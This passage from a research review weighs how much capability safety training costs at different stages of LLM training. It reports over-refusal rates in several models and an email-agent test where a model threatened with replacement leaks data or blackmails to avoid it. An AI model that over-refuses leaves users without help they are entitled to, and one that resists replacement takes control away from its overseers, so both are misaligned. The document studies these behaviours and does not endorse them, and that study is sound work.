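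Lin and colleagues found that models that gained more reward from RLHF also lost more of their earlier abilities. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, report that the most effective remedy in that work was model averaging, which takes a weighted average of each parameter's values before and after RLHF. It requires no further training, and the developer can try many weightings of the same two models. Averaging helps if the loss of ability accelerates as the model moves further from its starting point. For example, if safety rises in proportion to the distance and the loss of ability grows with the square of the distance, a halfway model keeps half the safety gain but suffers a quarter of the loss.

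### Why reasoning models can lose so much

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, in which each response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and another on SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning about each request. The reasoning column averages scores on a mathematics competition, a broader set of mathematics problems and GPQA's science questions.

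| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less but also improved safety much less, so we can't tell from the table which dataset is better at the same level of safety. On a second model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

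On a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only one point. A related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suggested that text resembling a model's own output might do less damage. But SafeChain also made the 32B model only slightly safer, so the drop may have been small because the training changed the model little.

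Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having s1.1-7B, a smaller relative, rewrite existing safety examples in its own words. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

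| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own words | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

In the R1-ACT row, both versions gave safe answers 98.4% of the time, but training on the original examples lowered reasoning accuracy by 36.7 points, while training on examples the model had first rewritten lowered it by 15.5. More than half of the original loss therefore came from how the examples were written, and a developer could have avoided it. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning fell further the more the training data differed from the model's usual output. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless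 ones.

The absolute scores are less reliable than the differences between them. The tests allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer combined, which is tight for a model that reasons at length. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the score of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, whereas *EvalSafetyGap* finds no reason to assume that safety must reduce usefulness. The rewriting experiment supports the survey's view for at least much of the loss. Both sets of experiments also used a crude recipe, with five passes over pure safety data and no reasoning problems to counteract forgetting. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much capability safety fine-tuning can remove than of how much loss is unavoidable.

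### Removing the conflict from each update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent forgetting by changing the direction of each training step. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect. They used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 that test truthfulness.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each set. These gradients are the directions in which the model would get worse at each ability fastest.
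3. Turn them into directions *u*₁ and *u*₂ of length one, at right angles to each other.
4. Calculate the safety gradient *g* as usual, then subtract the parts that lie along those directions: *g*′ = *g* − ⟨*g*, *u*₁⟩*u*₁ − ⟨*g*, *u*₂⟩*u*₂.
5. Update the model with *g*′ in place of *g*.
6. Recalculate the protected directions regularly, because they shift as the model changes. The interval was 30 steps in SFT and 5 in DPO.

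The remaining update is at right angles to both protected gradients, so it leaves the protected losses unchanged, though this is guaranteed only for small steps and only on the chosen examples. Of all directions at right angles to both gradients, it lowers the safety loss fastest.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. They compared projection with two methods derived from the early repairs, averaging the weights and mixing in 10,000 general instruction examples. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety. SimpleQA has short factual questions, and AdvGLUE has language tasks with deliberately tricky wording. Higher scores are better in every row.

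| Test | Before | Plain safety training | Averaged weights | General data mixed in | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
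| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.3 | 74.9 | 72.4 |

Projection helped most clearly with instruction following. Plain safety training lowered IFEval by 12.4 points, while projection lowered it by only 0.4 with about the same safety. Averaging was a useful compromise that reversed 69% of the IFEval loss, but it kept only 56% of the safety gain on StrongReject, far less than projection. However, projection didn't help on GPQA, and it increased the loss on MMLU from 1.4 points to 2.9. The protected examples covered helpfulness and truthfulness, and the method can't be expected to preserve abilities that the examples don't cover.

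The paper's headline "average gain", which rises from 34.0% to 42.7%, makes the improvement look broader than it was because it averages relative changes, so a low score can dominate it. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 0.5% to 3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, projection raised IFEval from 43.3 to 57.7 but lowered WildChat from 59.4 to 45.8, so some of that model's recovered ability may reflect weaker safety training.

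Calculating the extra gradients also takes time. In the SFT stage, plain training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data took just over four hours. Projection made this stage about 60% longer, but the stage takes a negligible share of the total compute.

Sun, Liu and colleagues use a related projection inside reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Theirs changes the safety gradient only when it opposes the reasoning gradient:

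*g*′ = *g*ₛ − (min(0, ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩) / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

If the two agree, the minimum is zero and the update does not change. Orthogonal projection removes the shared part whether or not they agree, including any part that would have improved both. The training also mixes in mathematics, programming and general reasoning problems. A grading model rewards the trained model for recognising harmful intent, keeping both its reasoning and its answer harmless, and offering something useful when it refuses.

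Average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge changed little, from 45.9% to 47.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion and from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. On DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where its score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the projection it scored 32.5%, and without the reasoning problems 30.1%, so the older method of mixing in other data helped at least as much on this test as the newer projection.

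The near-zero averages may also understate the capability loss. The finished models had been trained on reasoning problems that the starting models had not seen, so a fair baseline would be a model trained on those problems alone. If that training would have added two points, a model whose score didn't change has lost two points to safety training.

### Over-refusal when test scores hold up

The same experiments show a cost that capability tests miss. Sun, Liu and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter models harmless questions that sound dangerous. Safety is the average share of safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts.

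| Model | Refuses harmless questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The average score on mathematics, programming and knowledge fell by less than a point for the version in the fourth row, but that version refused nearly half of the harmless questions. Adding harmless examples, and rewarding the model for recognising them and answering well, cut these refusals by more than half but lowered the safety score by three points. The resulting model did better than STAR-1 on both safety and over-refusal, but it still refused almost five times as many harmless questions as before safety training.

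Part of the problem is that refusal training teaches a model only to comply or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on whether the answer itself is safe, so the model can give the harmless part of what someone wants. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated this version about as safe as one with refusal training and preferred it when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. Its remaining mistakes were also less severe. OpenAI's production models showed the same pattern, with GPT-5 scoring 0.90 for safety against 0.85 for o3 and also being more helpful, although the two models differ in many other ways. Some over-refusal therefore comes from training a model to refuse, and a developer can avoid it without accepting less safety.

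### Training safety and capability in separate models

Reflection trained two full-sized teacher models from the same midtrained base, then merged what they had learned into a third model, the student. This avoided running safety training on top of its finished reasoning model. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token.

The agentic teacher was trained on programming, mathematics, science and tool use in a very large reinforcement learning run. The alignment teacher was trained to follow instructions, converse helpfully, admit ignorance and stay safe. Safety made up only 1.6% of its SFT examples and 5% of its reinforcement learning, and the safety tasks in reinforcement learning included five harmful ones for every harmless one. The reward counted both refusing a harmless request and complying with a harmful one as failures.

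The student also started from the base. It first had a round of SFT on the two teachers' training data and on answers the teachers had written. It then went through distillation, in which the student writes its own answer to a prompt and one teacher gives its probabilities for every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. RLHF also uses KL divergence, but to keep a model near its starting point rather than to move it towards a better model.

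The type of task determines which teacher trains the student. The agentic teacher is used for programming and mathematics, and the alignment teacher for safety. For tasks such as following instructions, each teacher is equally likely to be chosen. The two kinds of training can conflict because the student has a single set of parameters. But every batch can include mathematics problems with the agentic teacher's answers as the target. This counteracts forgetting, as pretraining text did for InstructGPT, and provides a much more precise signal.

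On ten tests of programming, mathematics and science, the agentic teacher averaged 64.0 and the student 65.0. The student was worse on four, by at most 3.2 points, and better on six, by up to 4.9. A developer can apparently add safety and conversational training this way without a visible drop in the skills customers pay for. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training on capability, because the student also had other training that the agentic teacher lacked. The right control would be a student trained by the same process without the safety tasks.

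During the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and helpful responses to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered those refusals by 4.4% and raised helpful responses by 9.9%. If these percentages compound, the final model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than after SFT and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones, so over-refusal remains sizeable.

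In an early version, Reflection improved results by increasing the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the training data and recipe the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% and success on harmful requests fell by 3.1%, both in relative terms. This fits the older finding that larger models lose less from safety training, though the early studies did not measure over-refusal. The method also requires a second full-sized model and a distillation run, so Reflection used extra compute and engineering to avoid some of the capability loss that a simpler pipeline might have caused.

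### Safety training and the rest of post-training

Most of a model's usable skill also appears in post-training, so comparing a base model with the finished assistant is a poor way to measure the effect of safety training. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training added 22.6 points of accuracy before safety fine-tuning removed 7 or 31 points. The reasoning training also raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, so some of the later safety fine-tuning was undoing that side effect. Training labeled as alignment can also add skill. Beam's alignment teacher scored 78.0 on a test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 66.3 for the agentic teacher.

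To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers need two models whose post-training differs only in the safety data. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) built such a pair from the base model Qwen3-8B. Both versions trained on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions in several languages. One also trained on 20,000 more of these instructions, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples based on Olmo 3's recipe. For harmless questions that sound dangerous, GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful of the two models' answers.

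In English, the model without safety training won 57.9% of the comparisons. Two equally helpful models would each win half if there were no ties, so the safety data made answers to these questions noticeably less useful. These questions are the kind most likely to provoke a refusal, so the difference would probably be smaller on everyday requests. Some of the loss may also come from the 20,000 ordinary instructions that the safety examples replaced, but a developer with a fixed training budget would still incur it.

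In the other languages, the model without safety training won only 41.6% of comparisons on average. The safety examples were all in English and seem to have had less influence on answers in those languages, to harmless questions and presumably to harmful ones too.

Yoon and colleagues also examined four released models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They couldn't repeat the companies' training without the safety data, so they removed the direction in each model's weights that produces refusals and compared the result with the original. This control is less exact than retraining because the change might affect other behaviour, but scores on ordinary multilingual tasks suggested that it did not harm some languages much more than others. For most of these models, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English, even where it gave speakers of those languages less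 protection.

Refusals explained most of the gap between languages on the hardest set of questions but little of it on the other two. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more usable detail or covered more of the question. A developer who counts only refusals, or tests only in English, would miss this part of the capability loss.

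## Which stage is cheaper for the same amount of safety

Which stage sacrifices less capability depends on the kind of safety. Teaching a model to refuse requests sacrifices less in post-training. Filtering the pretraining data is a better way to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject than suppressing the knowledge afterwards. For values, such as honesty when a lie would be useful, the answer depends largely on whether the developer can show the model clear examples of the right conduct. The evidence comes from a few experiments that vary both stages, or vary one and hold the other fixed. Most of them measure safety in much more detail than capability.

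### An early comparison

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared the two stages directly. Their models were tiny even then, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. They wanted the models to avoid toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text, and the researchers tried five ways of using the scores:

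- Filtering drops documents with a poor average score.
- Conditional training puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the words in badly scored sentences, where ordinary training would raise it.
- Reward-weighted regression gives well-scored sentences more weight in training.
- Advantage-weighted regression also changes the weights, but according to how far each score exceeds a running prediction of it.

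Conditional training gave the best balance of safety and capability. Ordinary pretraining maximises the log-probability of the sentences *x*₁ to *x*ₙ in a document. Conditional training maximises

log *p*(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ)

where *c*ᵢ is the "good" marker if the score of sentence *x*ᵢ reaches a chosen threshold, and the "bad" marker if it doesn't. The model still learns grammar and facts from toxic sentences, but it learns to produce toxic wording only after the "bad" marker. When the model is in use, the developer puts the "good" marker in front of whatever it is about to write. SafeLM's warning token is a later version of the same idea.

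Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a passage is toxic, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. It had little effect on language ability. The conditionally trained model predicted the last words of passages slightly more accurately than the ordinary model and, after fine-tuning, did nearly as well on a set of language tasks.

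Programming was the exception. Models trained to follow the style guide solved fewer problems on HumanEval, a programming test, than the ordinary model did. Only filtering closed the gap, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Yet filtering did worst on the study's other measure of capability, moving the coding model's predictions furthest from those of a much stronger model.

Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the scores only for the rest, about 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. Every model trained on the same total amount of text. On personal information, where lower is better, the model trained with scores throughout reached 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model that used them for the last half and 0.0023 for the one that used them for the last tenth. An attacker needed ten rounds of improving its prompts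 to make the model trained with scores throughout leak as much as a fine-tuned model leaked after one round.

Besides starting earlier, the model trained with scores throughout had ten times as much scored text as the one that used them only for the last tenth of training, and the researchers link the result to the quantity of feedback. The fine-tuning methods were also weaker than they would be today. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it didn't compete with supervised fine-tuning. None of the models was later made into a chat assistant, so we can't tell whether the advantage would have remained after ordinary post-training.

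Scoring all the text added a lot of compute because the models were small. Like the models, the toxicity classifier had about 124 million parameters, so by the usual rules of thumb, running it over the training text took about a third as much compute as training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same classifier would add about 0.6% to the training compute.

### Varying the pretraining and the fine-tuning

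*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to current practice. The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power. A language model then wrote short first-person reflections on pretraining documents in light of the constitution. The researchers inserted these reflections into about 10% of the documents, split evenly by volume of text between harmful and harmless documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and added about 0.55% to the training text.

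The study compared five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text without the harmful documents. The other three were trained with reflections throughout pretraining, only in a late midtraining phase, or in both. The early and late versions used the same reflections, so a difference between them comes from timing, not content. All five were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the style of the reflections.

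After fine-tuning, the model with early reflections chose the option that fits the constitution in 66.7% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. Guessing would score 25%. The researchers also tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, in which one choice might involve deception or seizing power. The table shows how many percentage points the early reflections added, in this experiment and in a smaller one that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

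| Test | Compared with ordinary text, small / large | Compared with late reflections, small / large |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in dilemmas | 2 / 18 | 4 / 19 |
| Harder questions about the constitution | 6 / 18 | 7 / 14 |

The benefit of starting early was greater for the larger of the two models tested, although two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. But in dilemmas about accepting correction from humans, the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices, which matters to a developer who wants to be able to correct the model later.

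Resistance to jailbreaks followed a different pattern. All three versions with reflections complied with fewer harmful requests than the other two, but late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Sam and colleagues similarly found that starting rewritten safety text after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave more protection against attack strings optimised for each model than starting at the beginning. If jailbreaks are the only concern, neither result gives developers a reason to include safety text from the first token.

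Minder and colleagues also varied the post-training, changing the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 60% while keeping the total at 300,000. Attack success dropped sharply with the first safety examples and fell only modestly further once their share passed 5%. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas hardly changed, and the versions with early reflections stayed ahead at every share.

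This is the best evidence that more refusal training doesn't improve a model's values. It doesn't show that fine-tuning in general can't improve them, because the safety examples covered harmful requests and jailbreaks, not moral dilemmas. The reflections also contained about 2.7 billion tokens, roughly 36 times as many as all the answers in the standard fine-tuning set. A fairer test would fine-tune the ordinary model on far more examples of the values in question.

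The benefit of the early reflections also depended on the fine-tuning that followed. When the researchers replaced the matching answers with ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the extra benefit in the dilemmas disappeared. A developer who adds reflections to pretraining must therefore also adapt the post-training data. This took little compute here, about 160 GPU-hours to write the matching answers.

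### What the reflections cost

The five versions scored similarly across eleven standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. The two with a midtraining phase of reflections did slightly worse at the larger model size but not at the smaller one. Minder and colleagues suggest that this could be chance, or that the new persona took up some of the model's limited capacity for factual knowledge. The late reflections also lengthened the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero, from about 25,000 steps to 73,000, and this may have contributed. Each version was trained only once, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right.

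Over-refusal hardly differed between the versions either. The experiment also partly explains why SafeLM, the model trained on rewritten harmful text, refuses many harmless requests. SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When the researchers fine-tuned SafeLM's base model with their own method, the figure fell to 17.3%, about the same as for their own models. Most of SafeLM's over-refusal therefore came from its post-training and not from the rewritten pretraining text. However, attacks also succeeded more often after the new fine-tuning.

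The largest measured drawback was the extra compute. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice the 6,300 it took to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model. The share would be smaller for a larger model. Annotating the same proportion of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 143,000 GPU-hours, roughly an eighth of what it took to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. This is far more than the filters discussed earlier need, and a developer would have to be confident that the improvement in the model's values is real before using that much compute.

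### Trading documents for fine-tuning examples

A developer can also train a model on documents to reduce the amount of fine-tuning it needs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, which states how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that follow the spec. The idea is that the documents explain the reasons for good conduct, which example conversations alone leave unclear.

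A toy experiment illustrates this. Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

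The safety test was harder. The model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by harmful means such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning contained only short conversations, with nothing like this situation. Misconduct rates were as follows:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor safety fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
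| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar level of safety than without them. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the examples contained no reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they did.

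The exchange rate measures only the fine-tuning data saved and leaves out the documents that replaced it. At the top of the range, the two may be about the same size. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, 80,000 conversations contain about 40 million tokens, and the documents contain about 41 million. Training on either takes very little compute. At the speed of Olmo 3's pretraining, a 32-billion-parameter model would get through 41 million tokens in about eight GPU-hours. The saving therefore depends on which kind of text is harder to produce and check. Documents have an advantage if good conversations need expert review, but much less of one if a language model can write both.

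The advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods brought misconduct so close to zero that the test could no longer show whether the documents added anything. A company that already does a lot of post-training with reasoning may save little by adding the documents, while one with few good examples could save a lot.

The exchange rate also doesn't measure lost capability. Two methods could need very different amounts of data to reach the same safety score and still reduce a model's math ability by the same amount.

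### When the fine-tuning data conflict with the documents

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such documents can be relied on. In its invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and control models trained on the same amount of ordinary text. All the models then trained on 8,192 fine-tuning examples of crew assignments. In the ambiguous examples, the charter and the lowest price led to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which principle the clerk was using.

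The researchers then presented cases in which the two principles disagreed. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of midtraining:

| Fine-tuning examples | Follows charter after charter documents | Follows charter after ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 5% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% |
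| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% |

With ambiguous examples, the documents raised adherence to the charter by 53 points. When 164 of the 8,192 examples were changed to favour the cheapest crew, adherence with the documents was only eight points higher than in the control. Increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised adherence only from 13% to 17%.

In the lower half of the table, 164 clear examples in favour of the charter raised the control model's adherence from 37% to 77%, most of what 190 million tokens of midtraining had achieved. When every example favoured the charter, the midtraining documents added nothing, so anyone able to write clear examples for this task would be wasting money on the documents.

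In many real cases, the documents would be less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fitted both principles equally well, so only the changed examples distinguished between them. A developer's safety data would normally include many clear examples of the right behaviour.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the email-agent experiment by Li and colleagues, this time with some fine-tuning examples that contradicted the spec. The remaining examples did demonstrate good conduct. When 2% of the examples were contradictory, misconduct by Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31% with documents and from 44% to 65% without them, so the documents still halved misconduct. At 20%, misconduct by the model with documents reached 67%, about the same as for a model with no safety training. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its level before safety training only when 80% of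 the examples were contradictory.

Documents were most useful for rules that the fine-tuning did not demonstrate. Developers hope documents will cover situations that fine-tuning can't demonstrate, and in one version of the crew experiment they did so only partly. The fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time after training on charter documents and 19% after training on ordinary text. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when the documents described these two rules without a worked example.

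The type of post-training also mattered. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents gave a lead of only eight points after reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases, much less than after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is a growing part of commercial post-training, so comparisons based on supervised fine-tuning may be too favourable to documents.

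Baines and colleagues report that after GLM-4.5-Air was midtrained on the synthetic documents, its MMLU scores barely changed, its IFEval scores fell slightly, and its over-refusal rose somewhat. The loss of general knowledge seems small, but a developer who measured only MMLU would miss the other effects. Most of these results come from a single run.

### The missing control

None of these experiments fully shows which stage loses less capability for the same amount of safety, because they change several things at once. Safety text in pretraining usually consists of documents, while safety text in post-training consists of conversations. There is usually far more text in the documents, and it often covers different situations. If the model trained on documents is safer, the cause could be the timing, format, amount or content of the text.

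The missing control is a model trained on the same documents after pretraining. A full experiment would start with one ordinary base model and one that had the documents mixed into its pretraining data. The ordinary model would go through post-training, then train on the same quantity of the same documents, then have a short round of fine-tuning to restore its chat behaviour. A third model would train on conversations with the same content and number of tokens. The researchers would compare all three models on safety and capability, then compare them again after benign fine-tuning.

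If late documents worked as well as early ones, a developer could build the product first, test it, and add the documents only if testing showed they were needed. Adding them during pretraining would make sense only if that provided extra safety or made the safety more durable.

Several studies make part of this comparison. Minder and colleagues matched the content and varied the timing, but both of their versions received the reflections before post-training. Tice and colleagues got much of their benefit from a short stage at the end of midtraining, also before post-training. In the constitutional midtraining experiment, no model received the same material in the form of conversations.

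*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) varies the format instead. Brazilek and Tidmarsh took an already post-trained Llama model and trained it further on either documents that link AI systems with compassion for animals or questions and answers with similar content. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for the one trained on questions and answers. Both kinds of training came after the original post-training, so documents can have a large effect even when they are added after pretraining.

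But the model trained with documents learned from 5.12 million tokens, and the other from only 0.19 million, because a model trained on conversations normally learns only from the answers. Given this 27-fold difference, the result doesn't show that the document format is better. A developer could narrow the gap by writing more questions and answers.

Baines and colleagues ran the closest thing to the missing control, on a 12-billion-parameter model and the crew task. One version trained on the charter documents before instruction tuning, and another after 90% of it. A third used grafting, which trains two copies of the base model separately and adds both changes to the original parameters:

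*W*_final = *W*_base + Δ*W*_instructions + Δ*W*_documents

Grafting would let a developer train on the documents at any time and add the result to an existing assistant. The comparison used the same documents in every version, but it used only 16 million tokens of midtraining, and its fine-tuning examples were ambiguous. It measured which crews the models chose, but not any loss of capability. Repeating it with real safety goals and capability tests would take far less compute than another pretraining run.

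Model size may also affect the answer. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections had almost no effect on values in a 3-billion-parameter model. In the crew task, midtraining had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose, but worked on models of 12 billion parameters and above. The advantage of starting at the first token might therefore shrink in models large enough to learn from a short midtraining phase. However, that advantage grew between the two sizes that Minder and colleagues tested, so testing this possibility would require a larger model.

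### Durability as part of the price

Two models that are equally safe at release may not give up the same amount of capability overall, because one may need safety repairs sooner. For example, the benefit of training on Maini and colleagues' rewritten text appeared only after benign fine-tuning.

One way to include durability is to add up the cost of safety over the life of the base model:

*total cost = initial cost + number of later fine-tunings × cost of each repair*

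A data-level intervention is worthwhile if it saves more effort on later repairs than it adds at the start. Repairs can take very little data. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data kept the rate at about 2% for every model.

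If each such repair takes six minutes on one GPU, a high estimate for a model this small, reflections that took 13,000 GPU-hours to write would have to prevent 130,000 repairs to save as much compute as they used. For refusals, they didn't prevent any. Durability alone can't justify using that much compute when the developer controls the later fine-tuning.

If a company releases a model's weights, other people can fine-tune the model and the company can't repair any safety that is lost, so only the safety that survives their changes counts. The early reflections do better by this measure, but only for values. After the chemistry training, all the models scored worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still scored best. They kept that lead when the researchers deleted the direction in the weights that produces refusals. That deletion also destroyed every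 model's resistance to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most.

Short midtraining can be much less durable, though it isn't always. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage of their animal-welfare documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. However, the constitutional midtraining described earlier kept most of its effect on blackmail after benign fine-tuning.

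### Refusals, values and dangerous knowledge

Post-training is the better stage for teaching refusals. A few thousand examples provide most of the benefit, and the developer can correct mistakes without changing the base model. The main drawback is over-refusal, which developers can reduce by changing the fine-tuning data, as SafeLM's base model showed. Adding safety text before post-training can make jailbreaks harder, but developers can wait until midtraining to add it. Including it from the start of pretraining is hard to justify unless the weights will be public. Even then, the evidence is mixed, since rewritten text slowed the loss of refusals but reflections didn't.

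The cheapest way to instill values depends on what the developer can demonstrate. If clear examples cover the important situations, fine-tuning on them is cheaper than writing millions of tokens of documents, and it worked just as well in the crew task. If those situations are too varied or too rare to demonstrate, adding documents in midtraining is a reasonable next step. This takes little compute and the developer can discard a failed attempt, but they have to check the rest of the fine-tuning data for examples that teach the opposite. Adding reflections throughout pretraining produced the most durable change in values, but it costs much more and the evidence comes from a single study of small models. A developer would be wise to try the cheaper methods first, and to run the missing control before paying for reflections at full scale.

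For dangerous knowledge, the usual post-training methods don't reach the same level of safety as filtering pretraining data, so we can't compare their capability losses at equal safety. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filter kept most of it out with little loss of capability, and later fine-tuning didn't easily restore it. If users will have the weights, filtering is clearly the better choice.

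The case for filtering pretraining data is weaker when the model stays on the developer's own servers. The developer can then block harmful requests and control fine-tuning, and may prefer a model that can still help a vaccine laboratory. If the model also has a search tool, the developer would need refusal training as well as the filter, and both would reduce the model's capabilities.

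## Estimating the full bill before committing to a pretraining run

Developers can test changes to the pretraining data on small models and extrapolate, instead of pretraining a second full-sized model for comparison. This predicts the effect on loss fairly well, but not how safely the finished assistant will behave. If the prediction is wrong, the developer may have to repeat the run, and even a small chance of that can add more to the expected cost than preparing the data does.

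### Forecasting the loss from small models

To forecast the data-level tax of adding synthetic documents, a developer would:

1. choose several proportions of safety text, such as 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%;
2. train models of four small sizes at each proportion;
3. measure each model's loss on separate test texts, such as web pages, code and science;
4. fit a data mixing law, a formula that predicts loss from the mixture, the size of the model and the amount of training;
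5. train two models of intermediate size, one with the safety text and one without, and compare the gap between them with the law's prediction;
6. if the prediction holds, extrapolate to the full run and convert the rise in loss into compute.

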